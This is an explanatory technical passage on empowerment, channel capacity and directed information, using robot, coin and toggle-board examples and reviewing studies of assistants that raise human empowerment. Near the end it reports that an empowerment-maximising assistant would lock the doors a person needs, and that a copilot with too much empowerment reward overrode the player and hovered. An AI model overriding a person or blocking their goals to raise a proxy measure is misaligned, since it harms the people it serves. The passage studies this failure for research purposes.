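Randomness in the environment is another reason to use some actions more than others. Suppose a robot can either walk, which always takes it to room A, or take a faulty lift, which takes it to room B half the time and to room A otherwise.

Let q be the probability that the robot takes the lift. It reaches room B with probability q/2, so the entropy of its final position is h(q/2). If an observer knows that the robot walked, they know where it is. If they know that it took the lift, they are still uncertain by 1 bit. The mutual information between the action and the room is therefore

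I(A;S'|s) = h(q/2) − q.

Taking the lift more often makes the final position more varied, but it costs 1 bit of noise each time. The slope of this expression is ½ log₂[(1−q/2)/(q/2)] − 1, which is zero when room A is four times as likely as room B. That happens at q = 0.4, and the capacity is

h(0.2) − 0.4 ≈ 0.322 bits.

Suppose the operator names room A or room B with equal probability. An obedient robot walks when it hears "A" and takes the lift when it hears "B". It uses the lift half the time, so its goal information is h(0.25) − 0.5 ≈ 0.311 bits.

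No other policy does better with these two goals. The robot gains nothing by matching the action frequencies that achieve capacity. Suppose that when it hears "B", it takes the lift 80% of the time and walks otherwise. It then uses the lift in 40% of all episodes, and the information between its action and the room rises to the full 0.322 bits. But part of that information is about the robot's random choice between walking and the lift, and the goal information drops to about 0.236 bits.

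A different set of goals can remove the gap without randomising. If the operator names room A 60% of the time, the obedient robot takes the lift in 40% of episodes and reaches the bound. Five equally likely errands would have the same effect if three required room A and two required room B.

Gaps of this kind are common but often modest. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculated the capacity of the 50,000 random one-step situations in which they had measured ambiguity and aliasing. Capacity averaged 0.585 bits and goal information averaged 0.497 bits, and capacity never fell below goal information in any situation. Every possible outcome in those simulations was also a possible goal, so the agent couldn't influence anything that the goals didn't cover.

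### Calculating the capacity

The walking-or-lift example is what engineers call a *Z-channel*: one input always arrives intact and the other sometimes turns into the first. It has an exact formula. Lecture slides from the University of Victoria give the capacity as

C = log₂[1 + (1−p) p^(p/(1−p))],

where p is the probability that the unreliable input fails. With p = 0.5, this is log₂ 1.25 ≈ 0.322 bits. If the lift failed only 15% of the time, the capacity would be 0.685 bits, and the robot would need to use the lift about 44.5% of the time to achieve it.

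Most channels have no such formula, so the usual method is the *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm*, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It starts with a guess at how often to use each action sequence and repeatedly improves it.

In round k, the current guess is pₖ(a), and pₖ(s'|s) is the distribution of outcomes that it produces. The algorithm first calculates how far the outcomes of each action sequence differ from that overall distribution:

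dₖ(a) = Σ p(s'|s,a) log₂ [p(s'|s,a) / pₖ(s'|s)],

where the sum runs over all outcomes. This is the KL divergence between the two distributions. A high value means that the outcomes of that sequence are distinctive. The algorithm then shifts probability toward the distinctive sequences:

pₖ₊₁(a) = pₖ(a) 2^dₖ(a) / Σ pₖ(b) 2^dₖ(b),

where the sum runs over all sequences b and keeps the total at 1. Sequences that become more frequent also become less distinctive, because the overall distribution moves toward their outcomes, so the process settles down.

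Each round brackets the capacity:

Σ pₖ(a) dₖ(a) ≤ C ≤ max dₖ(a).

The lower bound is the mutual information that the current guess achieves, which cannot exceed the capacity. The upper bound is the largest divergence from the current guess's distribution of outcomes. It holds because the capacity is an average of divergences from the best distribution's own outcomes. Measuring the divergences from any other distribution of outcomes, with the same weights, cannot lower their average, and the largest divergence is at least as large as the average.

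In the lift example, take the two actions equally often as the first guess. Room A then comes up 75% of the time and room B 25%. For walking, d = log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415. For the lift,

d = ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) ≈ 0.208.

Their average is 0.311 and the larger is 0.415, so the capacity lies between those two values. The update multiplies the probability of walking by 2^0.415 ≈ 1.333 and the probability of taking the lift by 2^0.208 ≈ 1.155. After rescaling, the robot walks 53.6% of the time and takes the lift 46.4% of the time. Repeating the calculation narrows the range.

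| Completed updates | Use of the lift | Lower bound (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.311 | 0.415 |
| 1 | 46.4% | 0.317 | 0.381 |
| 2 | 44.1% | 0.320 | 0.359 |
| Limit | 40% | 0.322 | 0.322 |

A tester who stops early should use the upper bound as the ceiling on goal information. After one update, the lower bound is 0.317 bits, below the 0.322 bits that the robot with five errands scores. Using the lower bound would make the robot seem to violate the inequality.

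The tester can also use the difference between the two bounds to decide when to stop. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ran the algorithm until this difference was below 10⁻⁸ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Salge and colleagues suggest running a fixed number of rounds, or stopping when the estimate hardly changes between rounds, which is simpler but doesn't guarantee that the estimate is close to the capacity. They also warn against starting any action at zero probability, because each update multiplies the current probability, so zero stays zero. If the first guess in the lift example is that the robot always walks, the estimate stays at 0 bits in every round, but the upper bound is infinite because the lift can lead to a room that has zero probability under that guess.

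*Squeezing the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm for faster convergence* (Yu, 2009) shows that the algorithm is slow when different actions have similar outcomes. By Yu's convergence-rate formula, the error in the lift's frequency is eventually multiplied by 0.625 each round, so the bounds come within 10⁻⁵ bits of each other after about twenty rounds. Yu speeds up the algorithm by multiplying every dₖ(a) in the update by a constant, which can be larger when the outcomes overlap more. For the lift, the largest constant with guaranteed convergence is 2, and the first update then lowers its frequency to 42.9% instead of 46.4%. In tests on 100 random channels with two inputs and eight outputs, the original algorithm sometimes took hundreds of rounds, while Yu's version never took more than 40.

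For agents that act over many steps, the number of action sequences is usually a bigger obstacle to calculating empowerment than the number of rounds the algorithm needs. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, calculated open-loop empowerment for a simulated agent looking for food in a 5 × 5 grid. The agent has five actions, so a horizon of five steps gives 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences. The algorithm typically needed about 50 rounds, and they had to run it separately for every situation the agent could be in. A horizon of ten steps would have let the agent take a second, more distant food source into account, but they judged that its almost 9.8 million sequences would require too much computation.

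Often, many of these sequences are redundant. Klyubin and colleagues point out that sequences with the same distribution of outcomes can count as a single action. On their open grid, all 3,125 five-step sequences lead to just 61 different cells. In a deterministic environment like this one, a tester doesn't need to list the sequences or run the algorithm. The tester can find the states reachable after one step, then the states reachable from those, and so on, and take the logarithm of the number of states reachable at step K.

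## How the bound changes when the agent observes and reacts

When an agent observes what happens and adjusts its actions, the mutual information between its goals and future states can exceed its open-loop empowerment. This can happen even in a game with one coin and two buttons.

### A coin and two buttons

Someone tosses a fair coin X in front of the agent, and it lands on 0 or 1. The agent then presses button 0 or button 1. A lamp stays off if the press matches the coin and comes on if it doesn't. With 0 for off and 1 for on, the final state is

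S' = A XOR X,

where A is the press and XOR ("exclusive or") gives 0 for equal values and 1 for different ones.

If the agent has to choose its button before the toss, the coin matches its choice half the time, so the lamp comes on with probability 1/2 whichever button it picks. Both buttons produce the same distribution of final states, and open-loop empowerment is therefore 0 bits.

Now the agent sees the coin X before it presses a button. The operator commands "off" (G = 0) or "on" (G = 1) with equal probability, and the agent presses G XOR X, which means it copies the coin to keep the lamp off and presses the other button to turn it on. The final state is G XOR X XOR X = G, so the lamp always matches the command. The goal information is therefore 1 bit, although open-loop empowerment is zero.

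The bound still fails if we replace the fixed sequences with the agent's actual presses. Because the coin is fair, the agent presses each button half the time whatever the command is, so its presses are independent of the command. The lamp always matches the command, so the presses are also independent of the lamp, and I(A;S'|s) is still 0.

The earlier proof fails at its first step, which assumed that someone who knows the start state and the actions can't predict the outcome any better by learning the goal. Here, someone who knows only that the agent pressed button 1 can't predict the lamp. The press depends on both the command and the coin, so someone who also knows the command can work out the coin and predict the lamp. I(G;S'|A,s) is therefore 1 bit instead of 0.

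Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which the agent has no influence on the states, which are pure noise. The agent's only action is to report whether the first state matches its goal. The goal alone gives no information about the states, but it does once the observer has the report.

With a single coin, the tester could start the clock after the toss and include the coin in the start state, which would raise empowerment to 1 bit. This doesn't help if chance intervenes after the agent has begun to act. Suppose a robot starts in room A and has two moves. On each move it can stay put or take a faulty lift, which carries it to the other room half the time and otherwise leaves it where it is. If it fixes both moves in advance, it ends in room B with probability 0 or 1/2, so its open-loop empowerment for the final room is about 0.322 bits. A robot that watches where it is can take the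 lift, stay if it arrives and try again if it doesn't, which gets it to room B 75% of the time. If the operator names the two rooms equally often, its goal information is

h(3/8) − ½ h(1/4) ≈ 0.549 bits.

### Directed information

A bound for reactive agents has to separate the agent's influence on the world from the world's influence on the agent. James Massey introduced a suitable measure, *directed information*, in 1990. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 1973 theory of two-way communication by Hans Marko.

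Let ξ = (S₁, …, S_K) be the sequence of states, where the agent takes action A_t just before state S_t. Write A_≤t for the actions up to and including step t, and S_<t for the states before step t. The directed information from actions to states is

I(A→ξ|s) = Σ I(A_≤t; S_t | S_<t, s),

where the sum runs over the steps from 1 to K. Each term measures how much the actions so far help to predict the next state, for someone who already knows the earlier states.

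Ordinary mutual information between the actions and the states splits into a similar sum, but each term includes all K actions, even those that come after S_t. A later action can carry information about an earlier state because the agent reacted to that state. James and Peter Massey showed in 2005 that the two directions add up exactly:

I(A;ξ|s) = I(A→ξ|s) + I(ξ→A|s).

The last term measures how much the earlier states help predict each action, given the earlier actions. If the agent never reacts, this term is zero and directed information equals mutual information.

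In the coin game, the toss is the first step and the press is the second. The agent can only wait during the toss, so the first term of the directed information is zero. The second term is I(A;S'|X), the information between press and lamp given the coin. Once the coin is known, each button leads to a different state of the lamp, so this term equals H(A|X), the uncertainty about the press given the coin. If the two commands are equally likely and the agent obeys them, this term is 1 bit.

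Suppose instead that the agent ignores its commands and always copies the coin, so the lamp stays off. The press then always matches the coin, so the mutual information between actions and states is 1 bit. The directed information from actions to states is zero, because the coin already determines the press. All of the mutual information comes from the agent's reaction to the coin.

### Closed-loop empowerment

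Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define closed-loop empowerment as the largest directed information that any way of acting can produce:

E_c(s) = max I(A→ξ|s),

where the maximum runs over all policies in which each action may depend on every earlier state and action. In the coin game it is 1 bit. One press between two buttons can't carry more, and an agent that presses at random achieves it.

This definition changes both the set of policies and the outcome variable, which is now the whole sequence of states. In the coin game, changing the outcome variable alone would give an open-loop empowerment of 1 bit, because an observer who sees both the coin and the lamp can work out which button the agent pressed, even if the agent chose it in advance.

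In other situations the agent needs to react. Suppose a screen shows a random code from 00 to 99, and a door opens only if the agent enters the same code. If the agent picks a code in advance, it does best by using all hundred equally often. The door then opens 1% of the time whatever the screen shows, and open-loop empowerment for the whole sequence is h(0.01) ≈ 0.08 bits. An agent that reads the screen can choose whether the door opens, so closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit. If the agent obeys the commands "open" and "shut" equally often, its goal information is also 1 bit.

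Closed-loop empowerment is often easier to calculate than the open-loop version. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the tester can work backwards from the last step:

V_k(s) = max [I(A;S'|s) + Σ p(s'|s) V_(k−1)(s')], with V₀ = 0,

where the maximum runs over distributions over single actions and the sum over next states. V_k(s) is the closed-loop empowerment with k steps left. The first term in the brackets is the information from the next move, and the second is the average empowerment of the states that the move leads to. For a horizon of ten steps, this method needs only ten rounds with one small problem per state, and the tester doesn't have to list any action sequences. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, describe a similar equation by Felix Leibfried and colleagues from 2019, which discounts later steps and can include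 a reward.

For the robot with the faulty lift, one move is worth 0.322 bits in either room, so the second term is the same wherever the first move ends. Two moves are worth 0.644 bits, which is more than the 0.549 bits of goal information that the watchful robot scores.

In a deterministic environment, observation makes no difference, so closed-loop and open-loop empowerment are equal when measured over the same state sequences. Both are the logarithm of the number of different sequences the agent can produce.

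Philippe Capdepuy's 2011 doctoral thesis had already adapted empowerment to reactive agents, defining it as the largest directed information from an agent's actions to its observations. Abel and colleagues build on that definition. If the agent observes the full state, Capdepuy's definition gives the quantity in the 2026 bound.

In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) study environments where noise can push an agent into an irreversible outcome. Open-loop empowerment underestimates the agent's control there because it ignores the corrections the agent could make along the way. Their *process empowerment* measures the influence of choosing between whole policies instead of between action sequences. They tested it on a windy bridge, in a noisy hallway with obstacles, and in a race where an opponent occasionally counteracts the agent. It agrees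 with the open-loop version in deterministic environments. They point out that process empowerment isn't simply the capacity with feedback from traditional information theory. The 2026 bound therefore doesn't automatically apply to it.

### The proof for reactive agents

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that

I(G;ξ|s) ≤ I(A→ξ|s) ≤ E_c(s),

and they also give a lower bound on goal information, which depends on how reliably the agent reaches its goals. The upper half has a proof much like the one for open-loop agents, except that it works one step at a time.

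At each step, the environment produces the next state from the current state and the action, without access to the goal. Someone who knows the states and actions so far therefore can't predict the next state any better by learning the goal:

I(G; S_t | A_≤t, S_<t, s) = 0.

This holds in the coin game because the coin and the press together determine what the lamp will do. The corresponding condition in the open-loop proof failed because it left out the coin.

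The chain rule then splits the information that the goal and the actions jointly carry about S_t in two ways. One way gives the zero above plus I(A_≤t; S_t | S_<t, s). The other gives

I(G; S_t | S_<t, s) + I(A_≤t; S_t | G, S_<t, s).

The two splits must be equal at every step. Adding them up over all steps gives

I(A→ξ|s) = I(G;ξ|s) + I(A→ξ|G,s).

The left side is the directed information. The first term on the right is the goal information, because the goal stays the same throughout the episode. The last term is the directed information that remains once the goal is known. It is the reactive version of goal-blind influence, and it can't be negative, which proves the first inequality.

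Suppose the agent in the coin game tries to obey but presses the wrong button 10% of the time. The agent presses each button half the time whatever the coin shows, so the directed information is still 1 bit. The lamp matches the command in 90% of episodes, so the goal information is 1 − h(0.1) ≈ 0.531 bits. The remaining 0.469 bits are goal-blind influence, because the agent's slips affect the lamp but are independent of the command.

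As in the open-loop proof, the second inequality holds because the agent's behaviour, averaged over all goals, is one of the policies over which the maximum is taken. This average can depend on past actions even if the policy for each goal depends only on the current state, because the agent's earlier actions are evidence about its goal, and therefore about what it will do next.

Closed-loop empowerment is also an upper bound on the goal information in the final state alone, since the final state is part of the sequence.

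As in the open-loop proof, the goal must affect the environment only through the agent's actions. The tester's record must also include anything the agent reacts to that affects the outcome. If a tester in the coin game records the lamp but not the coin, the directed information falls to I(A;S'|s), which is zero for the obedient agent, but the agent's goal information is still 1 bit, so the bound appears to fail. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues rule this out by assuming that everyone involved sees the full state.

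### Reaching the upper bound

Goal information equals closed-loop empowerment if the agent has no goal-blind influence and its average behaviour achieves the maximum.

A deterministic policy for each goal satisfies the first condition. The goal and the states so far then determine every action, so also knowing the actions doesn't help predict the next state, and I(A→ξ|G,s) is zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that an agent that only ever receives one goal therefore generates no directed information, however well it pursues that goal.

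To meet the second condition, the tester must be free to choose the goals and their prior. A policy that achieves closed-loop empowerment usually involves random choices, but the agent can make all of them before the episode begins by deciding what it would do in every situation that could arise. Each complete set of decisions is a deterministic plan, and drawing plans with the right probabilities reproduces the policy exactly. If the tester makes each plan a goal and gives that goal the plan's probability, goal information reaches closed-loop empowerment.

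In the coin game, pressing at random achieves the maximum, and the agent can reproduce random pressing with either of two pairs of plans. In the first pair, one plan copies the coin and the other presses the opposite button. In the second, one plan always presses 0 and the other always presses 1. If the agent picks a plan at random from one pair, each combination of coin, press and lamp is as common as it would be with the other pair. Both pairs score 1 bit when the tester records the coin and the lamp. If the tester records only the lamp, the first pair still scores 1 bit, but the second scores zero.

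For the final state alone, the capacity of the channel from plans to final states is often a tighter bound than closed-loop empowerment. The ordinary data-processing inequality applies because the goal affects the choice of plan, and the plan affects the final state. For the robot with the faulty lift, the best plan for reaching room B works 75% of the time, and staying put always leaves the robot in room A. This is a Z-channel with a failure rate of 25%, and its capacity is about 0.558 bits.

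| Two moves with the faulty lift | Bits |
|---|---|
| Open-loop empowerment, final room | 0.322 |
| Goal information of the watchful robot | 0.549 |
| Capacity from plans to the final room | 0.558 |
| Closed-loop empowerment, both rooms in order | 0.644 |

The drawback is the number of plans. An agent with m actions in each of n possible situations has mⁿ plans. The coin game has only four, but a longer task can easily have too many to list.

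### How much observation can help

Observation helps an agent because it makes the outcome more predictable for each goal, which lowers H(S'|G,s). Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd found a limit on this effect in 2000, when they studied controllers that try to reduce a system's entropy. In their model, a system starts in a random state X, a controller picks a setting C, possibly after measuring X, and the system moves to a new state X'. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that

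H(X) − H(X') ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_open is the largest entropy reduction that a controller can achieve without measuring anything. Each bit of information that the controller gathers about the system can therefore reduce entropy by at most one additional bit.

A longer paper by the same authors, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a proof that groups the episodes by the controller's setting. Within each group, the controller does the same thing to every state, just as it would without a sensor, so it removes at most ΔH_open from the group's entropy. On average, this gives

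H(X'|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open.

H(X') is at least as large as H(X'|C), because knowing the setting can't increase uncertainty on average. Subtracting H(X') from H(X) then gives the limit, since H(X) − H(X|C) is I(X;C). ΔH_open has to be the maximum over all initial distributions, because the states within a group may be distributed differently from the original states.

Their main example has the same rules as the coin game. The system is a single bit, and the controller can leave it alone or flip it. Neither action reduces entropy by itself, so ΔH_open is zero. With a perfect sensor, the controller gathers 1 bit about a fair coin and can always bring the system to 0, which removes 1 bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, both the information it gathers and the entropy reduction fall to 0.531 bits. An agent that plays the coin game with this sensor gets the lamp right 90% of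 the time, so its goal information is also 0.531 bits.

A controller can also waste the information it observes. Touchette and Lloyd consider a controller that measures a position and then subtracts the reading to bring the system to zero. Suppose the position and the sensor's error follow normal distributions with the same variance. The reading carries half a bit of information about the position, but subtracting all of it leaves the position as spread out as before, so entropy doesn't fall. If the controller subtracts only half the reading, it halves the variance and removes exactly half a bit of entropy.

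In a chaotic system, every available action may increase the uncertainty about the state. To keep that uncertainty from growing, the controller then has to gather at least as many bits at each step as are added by the action that increases it least. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis from entropy to general convex cost functions.

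The limit concerns how predictable the final state is, so a controller that reliably produces the wrong state reduces entropy just as much. For a goal-conditioned agent, the limit also has to be applied to each goal separately. In the coin game, the press carries 1 bit about the coin if the command is known but none otherwise, because the agent copies the coin for one command and does the opposite for the other.

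### Influence and responsiveness

Abel and colleagues study the two directions of information together. They define an agent's *plasticity* as the directed information from its observations to its actions, which measures how much the agent responds to what it observes. If the agent and the environment swap roles, the agent's plasticity becomes the environment's empowerment.

For a given agent and environment, the information flowing from actions to observations and the information flowing from observations to actions add up to the total mutual information between the two. This total can't exceed the amount of information the actions can carry or the amount the observations can carry, whichever is smaller. An agent therefore can't have maximum influence and maximum responsiveness over the same period, although it can alternate between them.

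They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end of the row, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse has the most to learn and no influence. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from the light. In the rooms between, the lever works some of the time. In a post with the same title as the paper, Abel (2025) summarises the result as a conflict between the capacity to steer and the capacity to adapt.

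The coin game has the same trade-off. A single press can carry at most 1 bit, and in each of the following cases the information in the two directions adds up to exactly 1 bit.

| Agent's behaviour | Influence, I(A→ξ\|s) | Responsiveness, I(ξ→A\|s) | Goal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses at random | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always keeps the lamp off | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Obeys, both commands equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1 |
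| Obeys, "off" 90% of the time | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The agent that always keeps the lamp off has complete control over it, but its influence is zero by this measure. Any deterministic policy that doesn't receive a goal also has zero influence, because the states so far determine its actions. This helps to explain a result by Lucas and Precup, who trained an agent to maximise plasticity in an environment with two states. The agent ended up with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. Its empowerment had to be zero because its policy was deterministic, whatever effect its actions had. In a larger grid, their agent could choose between an orderly room and one where every move led to a random place, and it went to the random one.

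The agent that obeys two equally likely commands has a responsiveness of zero, even though it looks at the coin in every episode and couldn't obey otherwise. Its reactions cancel out when the tester averages over the two commands. For someone who knows the command, responsiveness is 1 bit and influence is zero, the reverse of the tester's figures. A goal-conditioned agent can therefore both observe the world and steer it despite the trade-off.

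## Why empowerment can far exceed the information goals use

Closed-loop empowerment is an upper bound on goal information, but an agent that reaches every goal perfectly may still have goal information far below that bound. Someone who wants to get to one of four rooms needs 2 bits of control. If the house also has a panel of light switches, they may have many more bits of empowerment, but the extra bits don't help them reach a room.

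### Where the bits go

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues split the distance from closed-loop empowerment down to goal information into two parts:

E_c(s) − I(G;ξ|s) = [E_c(s) − I(A→ξ|s)] + I(A→ξ|G,s).

The part in square brackets is the capacity margin (empowerment the agent doesn't use), and the rest is goal-blind influence (randomness in the agent's actions that the goal doesn't explain). Both parts use directed information, so the split also holds for agents that react to what they see.

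Goal information is also less than H(G) by the equivocation, which is the sum of aliasing (goals that share a behaviour) and ambiguity (behaviours that share outcomes).

All four losses are easy to produce in the hub. One occurs when an obedient robot only ever receives the commands "north" and "south", so it never uses two of its doors. The robot that tosses a coin between two permitted doors has goal-blind influence, and the robot with the steering fault has ambiguity. The robot with the bad microphone has aliasing if it always goes north for "north" or "east" and south for the other two commands. Each of the four robots has exactly 1 bit of goal information.

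| Robot | Empowerment | Capacity margin | Goal-blind influence | H(G) | Aliasing | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives only two commands | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad microphone | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Steering fault | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The steering fault lowers both empowerment and goal information, so it creates no gap between them. With the bad microphone, aliasing and the capacity margin are both 1 bit, because a robot that confuses its commands also leaves doors unused. The two quantities can differ, however. In the three-goal example of Modirshanechi and colleagues, where two goals share an action, aliasing is 0.67 bits but the capacity margin is only 0.08 bits.

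An agent with N possible goals needs at most log₂ N bits of influence, however much its environment allows. To use the rest, it would have to make random choices that serve none of its goals, so a large capacity margin is not a fault in the agent.

### The toggle board

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a simple environment to show how large the margin can get. A person stands in a hub next to N rooms and a board with m on–off switches. At each of T steps, the person can try to enter a room, flip one switch or wait. Once they enter a room, they stay there. Each possible goal is to reach a particular room, and none involves the switches. A robot assistant can either open the doors and freeze the switches, or lock the doors and free the switches.

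In an example with four rooms, seven switches and three steps, the doors are open and the person can enter any room at any step, or never enter one. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible trajectories, so empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. Someone with a goal goes straight to their room, which gives 2 bits of goal information. The remaining 1.70 bits are capacity margin, because the person could also choose when to enter but has no reason to delay.

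With the switches free, the person has eight distinguishable options at each step: flip one of the seven switches or leave them all alone. Each sequence of options produces a different trajectory, so three steps give 8³ = 512 trajectories and empowerment is 9 bits. But someone with a goal keeps trying a locked door, and nothing happens. The trajectory is therefore the same for every goal, and goal information is zero.

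| Working controls | Possible trajectories | Empowerment | Goal information | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | 13 | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| Switches | 512 | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |

An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment would therefore lock the doors. The person could use the switches to signal which room they want, but this would raise goal information to 2 bits at most, and they still wouldn't get into the room.

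The result also holds for the final state alone. After three steps, the board can be in 64 settings, while a person with open doors can be in five places. Empowerment is therefore 6 bits with the switches and 2.32 bits with the doors.

The gap has no limit, because empowerment keeps growing with the number of steps and switches. In general, the switches give

T log₂(m + 1) bits,

while the doors give log₂(NT + 1) bits, and goal information can never exceed log₂ N. With seven switches and 100 steps, empowerment is 300 bits with the switches and about 8.6 bits with the doors, and goal information is still at most 2 bits. More switches have a weaker effect, since their number appears inside the logarithm. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the switches always give more empowerment than the doors if there are at least N + 1 of them. With four rooms and three steps, even two switches are enough,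 because they give 27 possible trajectories against 13.

They argue that ordinary goals also distinguish far fewer outcomes than are possible. For example, people care whether a room is clean, but not where each particle of dust lies.

An obvious remedy is to leave the switches out of the outcome variable. Empowerment then falls to zero with the locked doors and stays at 3.70 bits with the open ones. But the designer has to know that nobody's goals involve the switches, and much of empowerment's appeal is that it requires no knowledge of goals. *Scaling Empowered Agents* also reports that training an agent to maximise empowerment is sensitive to how the agent represents the world, and leaves open how the two are related.

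### Fifty thousand random states

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed the toggle board to separate the two quantities as far as possible. They also simulated 50,000 random one-step states, in 1,000 environments of 50 each, which shows how closely the quantities agree in states not designed to separate them. For each of the eight actions in a state, they drew the probabilities of the five outcomes at random, with every possible set equally likely.

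On average, goal information was 85% of capacity (0.497 of 0.585 bits). Because the agent always took the action most likely to produce its goal, there was no goal-blind influence, and the whole difference was capacity margin. In about a third of the states, at least two goals shared an action. When exactly one pair did, aliasing was 0.4 bits, because two times in five the observer had 1 bit of uncertainty about which of the two goals the agent had.

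They then ranked the 50 states in each environment by capacity and by goal information. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, averaged 0.751, so the two rankings put about seven out of eight pairs of states in the same order. The same state ranked first in both in 57.8% of environments.

Two random choices among 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. The mistakes were also small, since the state with the most goal information was on average at the 98.3rd percentile for capacity. Agreement was lower in larger problems, with τ falling from 0.863 for three goals and four actions to 0.700 for eight goals and twelve actions.

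But the design favours agreement, as they point out. Every outcome is a goal, so none of the agent's influence is irrelevant. Each goal matches its own outcome, so no scrambled interface sends people to the wrong place. With only one step, capacity can't grow over time as it does on the toggle board.

A small change to the simulation would remove most of the agreement. Suppose half the states also had three lights, which the agent could set freely while taking one of its usual actions. The lights would add exactly 3 bits to the capacity of those states. Since five outcomes allow a capacity of at most 2.32 bits, every state with lights would rank above every state without them. Goal information would not change if the agent left the lights alone.

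### Goal information as a share of empowerment

Dividing goal information by empowerment gives a score between 0 and 1, which appears to measure how fully an agent uses its control. In the hub with four working doors, the obedient robot scores 1 and the robot that always goes north scores 0.

The ratio can distinguish a poor agent from a poor environment. Suppose two robots both reach the named room 70% of the time and each of the other rooms 10% of the time, so their goal information is 0.64 bits. One has perfect motors but often chooses the wrong door. Its empowerment is 2 bits, so its ratio is 32%. The other always chooses the right door, but its motors sometimes take it through another one. Its empowerment is 0.64 bits, so its ratio is 100%, and no policy could transmit more.

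The ratio is misleading when most of the empowerment is unrelated to the goals. On the toggle board with open doors, a person who always goes straight to the right room scores 2/3.70, or 54%. If the assistant also frees the switches, and the person can flip them from anywhere, there are 1,280 possible trajectories. Empowerment rises to 10.3 bits and the ratio falls to 19%, even though the person does the same thing and still succeeds every time. Adding more switches or steps can bring the ratio arbitrarily close to zero.

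Taking control away can also raise the ratio. With the switches frozen and only one step, the person can enter one of the four rooms or stay in the hub, so the ratio is 2/2.32, or 86%. If the assistant locks two of the doors, the person can no longer reach half of their possible goals, but the ratio rises to 95% because goal information falls to 1.5 bits and empowerment to 1.58.

When H(G) is smaller than empowerment, dividing by H(G) instead removes the effect of irrelevant switches, so the person who always succeeds scores 100% with or without them. The ratio for the locked doors is still 95%, because empowerment is smaller than H(G) there. A tester who reports a ratio should therefore also report both quantities in bits.

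### Assistants that raise a person's empowerment

An assistant often doesn't know what a person wants. It can try to infer the goal from the person's behaviour, but it may guess wrong or not consider the right goal at all. Increasing the person's empowerment seems to avoid the problem, because someone with more control should find it easier to reach whatever goal they have. Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed in 2017 that robots should keep human empowerment high, as a substitute for Asimov's laws of robotics.

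Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, compared inferring a person's goal with maximising their empowerment in a grid where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know which cell the person was trying to reach. Inferring the goal worked every time when the assistant considered only two possible goals, including the right one. The person succeeded in only 50% of trials when the assistant considered every cell, and in 55% when it considered a short list that left out the right goal. In the failures, the assistant put a block on the goal, and the person then waited next to it, which gave the assistant no further clues. An assistant that maximised empowerment always succeeded, although the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the assistant inferred the goal from a short list that included it.

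In another experiment, 20 people played *Lunar Lander*, a difficult game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site, with a copilot that could override their controls. The success rate was 17% with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that also received a reward for the player's empowerment. That reward had to be small, because if it was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, so the player could never land.

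Du and colleagues used random runs in these experiments instead of calculating channel capacity. In the game, they measured how widely the spacecraft's final positions varied across ten runs. In the grid, they counted the different states the runs ended in. This count has the same weakness as capacity on the toggle board, where the switches give 64 final states and the doors only five.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) instead uses effective empowerment, the information that a person's actions carry about future states when the person behaves as they usually do. The toggle board is a weaker objection to this measure. Someone who only ever tries the doors has no effective empowerment when the doors are locked, no matter how many switches they could have flipped, so the assistant would open the doors. But if the person fidgets with the switches,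 that influence also counts, even though it serves no goal.

Myers and colleagues also proved that high effective empowerment guarantees the person a minimum average reward over a long enough horizon. The proof assumes that the person's possible reward functions are spread evenly over all states, which isn't true of people who care about rooms but not switches. In experiments with simulated people, Myers and colleagues' assistant did better than Du and colleagues' method in grids with many blocks and in the cooking game *Overcooked*.

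The best evidence with real users comes from Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained a language model to complete code only as far as the next part was predictable, then leave the decision to the programmer. In a study with 18 participants, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than a standard one limited to short suggestions. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the standard one, and it made fewer (about 208 per person instead of 333). The tasks were all competitive programming problems, and the training method used only a rough estimate of an upper limit on effective empowerment. The study is therefore stronger evidence for assistants that leave decisions to people than for maximising empowerment itself.

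These experiments make a good case for such assistants when goals are hard to guess and the person mainly lacks room to act. The case is weaker when reaching a goal means giving up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will have fewer holiday destinations to choose from, but an assistant should not discourage them for that reason.

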